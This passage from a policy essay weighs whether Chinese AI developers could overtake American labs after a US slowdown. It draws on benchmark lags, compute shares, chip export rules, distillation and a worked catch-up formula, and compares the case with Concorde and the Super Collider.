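Foreign efforts that already had a working machine, such as Concorde, did best after the earlier American withdrawals. By this measure, AI looks easy for other countries to continue, because Chinese companies already offer models that do much of the same work as American ones.

### How far behind are the followers?

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the trained parameters, while a closed model is available only through its owner's service. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so the comparison is a reasonable but inexact stand-in for the gap between the two countries.

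*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, an earlier Chinese model, and 175 for Ergo, which Amazon released in December.

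This lag grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, and by 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind. A laboratory that releases a model every six months, each two months behind, is eight months behind just before its next release and five months behind on average. An estimate of the gap therefore depends partly on its date.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier depend on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, found that they had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. On cybersecurity alone, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions,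 deliberately or not, so the longer gap is probably a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work.

In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang says American laboratories lead by six to nine months. The state-owned China Daily reported in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), that the performance gap had shrunk to a record low of about 3%. But a 3% gap in test scores could take weeks or years to close. These figures also leave out models that companies have trained but not released.

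Even ten months is much shorter than the seven years or more that physicists waited for the LHC. If only one American company slowed down, the wait would be shorter still, because its nearest followers are other American companies. In late October Google's best model scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, against 169 for the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That gap is perhaps six weeks, since Epoch AI equates eight points with about four months. Anthropic reached 174 in November. A withdrawal by one company would resemble the cancellation of Isabelle, when another American laboratory already had a better machine nearly ready. It is harder to say what China would do if all the American companies slowed down together.

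### Compute and chips

Russia had a finished tunnel for its UNK collider but could not afford the magnets, and CERN finished the LHC partly because some 20 countries shared the cost. For AI, the scarce resource is compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The capacity added worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, so a sevenfold gap represents a little over two years of growth. China is therefore much further behind in compute than in models.

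Chinese chips cannot yet make up the difference. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as its American rival Nvidia. It forecasts that Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but not catch up, because export controls restrict the equipment Huawei needs. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The data centre has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

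China has plenty of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of its power supply that could help it narrow the gap with the US. But Huawei's chips do less computation per unit of electricity than Nvidia's, and cheap power is of limited use without enough chips.

Chinese laboratories have therefore relied on American chips, which they obtained mainly through smuggling and by renting them in foreign data centres. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips travelled through Malaysia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, put the rented capacity in 2026 at the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100 chips and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

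In November, a month after that forecast appeared, the American government moved to restrict the renting. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, a new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get round the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance at one site or across linked sites. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a leading laboratory uses.

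The rule also requires licences for exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American customers. It took effect on 19 November 2026, but data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Its main effects will therefore come in 2027, and the government could still change the rule after the public comment period closes on 19 January.

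If Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, it expects to release major models every 12 months or more instead of every six, according to unnamed people in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them said the rule could delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese company, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Nobody can check these predictions yet, but the shortage of compute is the clearest reason to doubt that China could take over the frontier quickly.

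### Who pays, and for what

Congress ended the SST and the Super Collider by refusing to pay for them. It cannot stop AI that way, because the money comes from customers and investors. To slow American AI, Congress would have to restrict what companies may do with their own money, which is harder than leaving an item out of a budget.

Private money also helps the followers survive, but it currently favours the leader. Wang writes that American laboratories can earn far more than Chinese ones. Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, so the developer has a harder time recovering its costs. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term gap depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue attracts the investment that pays for the next model. If the American industry slowed down, it might lose customers to Chinese companies,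 and the revenue from those customers would help the Chinese companies replace it. Under pacing, the American industry would keep selling its existing models, which would limit the effect.

AI differs more from the earlier projects in its value. Airlines doubted that Concorde could make money, and particle physics had no customers at all, while companies and governments already pay for AI. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes American AI companies as central partners in national security. Chinese models also have security uses. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, Z.AI's GLM 5.3 worked out how to attack six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A government that expects its rival to have such tools has a strong reason to keep paying for better ones.

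Customers who want AI do not always want the most advanced AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price. It concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Customers who choose the cheaper model resemble the airlines that bought 747s. A Chinese company could make good money by staying a few months behind the frontier while American companies paid to find out what works. Armies and intelligence agencies are less likely to accept a less capable model, so security is a stronger reason than sales to expect China to push past the frontier.

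### Progress in steps

When Congress cancelled the Super Collider, only a quarter of its tunnel had been dug, and that part was useless for physics. But an AI developer can release what it has built so far. Z.AI had planned to launch its flagship GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. When it fell behind schedule, the company released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters. Z.AI says that a new design lets the smaller model match others with two to three trillion parameters. If that is right, the company lost some time but still had a new model to sell.

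Because AI advances gradually, a follower's programme is much harder to stop. A shortage of money or chips leads to a weaker or later model, whereas a comparable shortage would have left a collider unfinished. Some steps are still large, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips working together, and a laboratory cannot always replace one big cluster with several small ones. On the whole, though, AI is easier to carry on than either of the main earlier projects.

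### What followers take from the leader

Concorde's makers and CERN did not need American parts or permission to finish building. The United States could later restrict where Concorde flew, but it could not stop the factories in Toulouse and Filton from building it. Chinese AI developers, however, depend on the United States for the things they build with.

Chips are one of these things, and the outputs of American models are another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. The documents describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones, partly to compensate for the shortage of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making this harder, and one of The Business Times' sources said their safeguards contributed to GLM-5.5's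 delay. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) adds that DeepSeek's next flagship has stalled too. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* bases its gloomy outlook on the same two pressures.

Indirect evidence suggests that this dependence is large. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. A Chinese laboratory progressing at the slower speed would fall almost six months further behind every year. But Raschka's figures do not show the gap steadily widening. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 have been roughly two to six months behind at launch.

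Copying is an obvious possible explanation for what has been making up the difference, but there are others. A follower knows which ideas have already worked and can skip many failed experiments. Reaching a given level of performance also gets cheaper very quickly, which helps whoever arrives later. Chinese engineers may get more out of each chip, and the estimate of 1.9 may be too high.

If Chinese developers have kept pace because they are more efficient, they could keep advancing at the same speed after passing the Americans. If they have kept pace by copying, they would slow down as they caught up, and even a stolen model would not put them ahead.

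### People

When the Super Collider was cancelled, about half of its scientists left physics, while hundreds of other American physicists went to work on the LHC. AI researchers have so far moved mostly to the leading country, the United States. Wang writes that many Chinese researchers go there for higher salaries, talented colleagues and access to much more compute.

A complete American stop would remove much of that attraction, and some of these researchers would probably take their valuable knowledge home, though they would have fewer chips to work with there. Pacing would give them less reason to leave, because the laboratories would still be hiring and would have more compute to spare for safety work. AI systems also do a growing share of the research now, and running them takes compute, so people may matter less than they did when the collider was cancelled. This condition makes it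 less likely that China would quickly take over the frontier, but the shortage of chips is a bigger obstacle.

### Would rivals relax or speed up?

Rivalry encouraged some of the earlier projects and discouraged others. Concorde prompted Kennedy to start an American SST, but the cancellation of the Super Collider helped the LHC by removing a reason not to fund it. Being beaten to the Moon seems to have weakened the Soviet Union's interest in going at all.

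In China's first public response to the calls for pacing, its foreign ministry called them "fearmongering". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks this had more to do with relations between the American and Chinese governments than with any permanent view, and that China may change its mind as its own companies find dangerous behaviour in their models. If so, an American slowdown might make restraint easier to defend in Beijing. But unlike CERN, Chinese AI companies do not need an American exit to justify their budgets, and there is little reason to expect them to lose interest if they suddenly have a chance to lead.

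American policy may also spur Chinese efforts on. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Washington and the American laboratories acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in a single month, and that Huawei is increasingly central to the options that remain. The restrictions slow China down in the short run, but over several years they give Huawei a protected market and a powerful reason to improve. That could leave China less dependent on the United States than it would otherwise have been. It is hard to predict how an American slowdown would affect Chinese effort overall, but China seems unlikely to ease off much without an agreement.

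### A worked example

Suppose that the American companies are six months ahead and all of them slow to half their previous speed. The six months, the half speed and the follower's speeds below are assumptions chosen to show how the result changes, and none of them is a forecast. As before, L is the lead in months and f is the leader's new speed as a fraction of its old one. If the follower moves at a fraction s of that old speed, it passes the leader after T months:

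T = L ÷ (s − f)

The replacement claim is also about delay, so the table shows how long the world would take to reach the level that the leader would have reached in 12 months at full speed.

| Assumed speed of the follower | When it passes the leader | When anyone reaches the 12-month level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | after about 7 months | after about 13 months | 1 month |
| 1 | after 12 months | after 18 months | 6 months |
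| 0.75 | after 24 months | after 24 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | never | after 24 months | 12 months |

A speed of 1 means the follower keeps improving as fast as the leader used to, which is roughly what open-weight models have done. The 1.4 comes from Mozilla's figures for the length of task that models can complete, which has been doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones (5.5 / 3.9 ≈ 1.4). At those rates, and with Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months even if the leader did not slow down. That is hard to reconcile with the other measurements, which do not show the gap closing steadily. Mozilla also campaigns for open-source AI, so the top row is best read as an extreme case.

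A speed of about 0.5 is worth considering for two reasons. Moonshot's release interval would double if it lost its overseas compute, although each model might then be a bigger improvement. Parrack's estimate gives nearly the same number, since a laboratory whose rival is 1.9 times as fast moves at 0.53 times its rival's speed. At exactly 0.5, the follower never catches up, because it needs 12 months to reach the leader's current level and the leader keeps improving during that time.

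In this range, small differences in the follower's independent speed greatly change how long it would take to catch up. At 0.53 it would need well over a decade, and at 0.75 it would need two years. Nobody knows a rival's independent speed as precisely as a government planning a slowdown would need to.

The follower's speed may also change. Suppose it moves at full speed for the first six months, by learning from models that American companies have already released, and so reaches today's American level. The leader is then ahead by only three months of progress at the old speed. If the follower slows to half speed once it has little left to copy, it stays that far behind. If it slows only to three-quarters speed, it passes the leader 18 months from the start.

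### Why China might carry AI on faster than CERN carried on the collider

In 1993 the LHC was still a plan, with no money, no working magnets and no tunnel of its own, and it took 17 years to reach energies well beyond the Tevatron's. Chinese AI companies already have trained models, paying customers and staff who have built several generations of models. They do not need a council of governments to agree before they start the next generation.

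They have also caught up quickly before. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, the open model Llama 2 scored about half as high as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had practically matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released only seven months earlier. American export controls were in force throughout.

Recursive self-improvement could then help the followers advance further. If American progress accelerated in the summer of 2026 because models had become good enough to do much of the research, a Chinese laboratory that reached the same level in 2027 could expect a similar boost. It would no longer need to learn from American answers, because its own models could propose and run the experiments. Meanwhile, the American companies would be holding back from this kind of progress. On this view, even a follower short of chips could overtake them, and the six-month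 delay in the table would be more accurate than the 12-month one.

### Why it might not

That boost would require compute to run the models doing the research. The Americans have several times as much compute as China, and even at half speed they could run more AI researchers than China can. If Parrack is right that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, a leader could slow to half speed by cutting its research compute to a quarter. Restoring the compute would restore the speed, an option that neither Boeing nor the Super Collider's laboratory had.

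The United States also has leverage over its followers that it never had over CERN. It can refuse them chips, close the data centres they rent and block the accounts they use for distillation, and it has been trying to do all three since November. Without these, Chinese developers might still match today's American models, as DeepSeek matched GPT-4o. Surpassing those models would be a different task, and one they have had much less practice at. Their measured lag of a few months shows how well they follow a fast-moving leader, so it does not establish how fast they would move without one.

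The case that China would catch up is stronger than the case that it would overtake. China would probably reach today's American level within about a year, and far sooner after an American withdrawal than the LHC passed the Tevatron after the SSC was cancelled. Whether it would then reach the level the Americans had stopped pursuing depends mainly on its independent speed. GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next major model should provide some of the first useful evidence of that speed. If they arrive in 2027 only a few months behind the best American models, despite the new restrictions, an estimate of 0.5 will look much too low.
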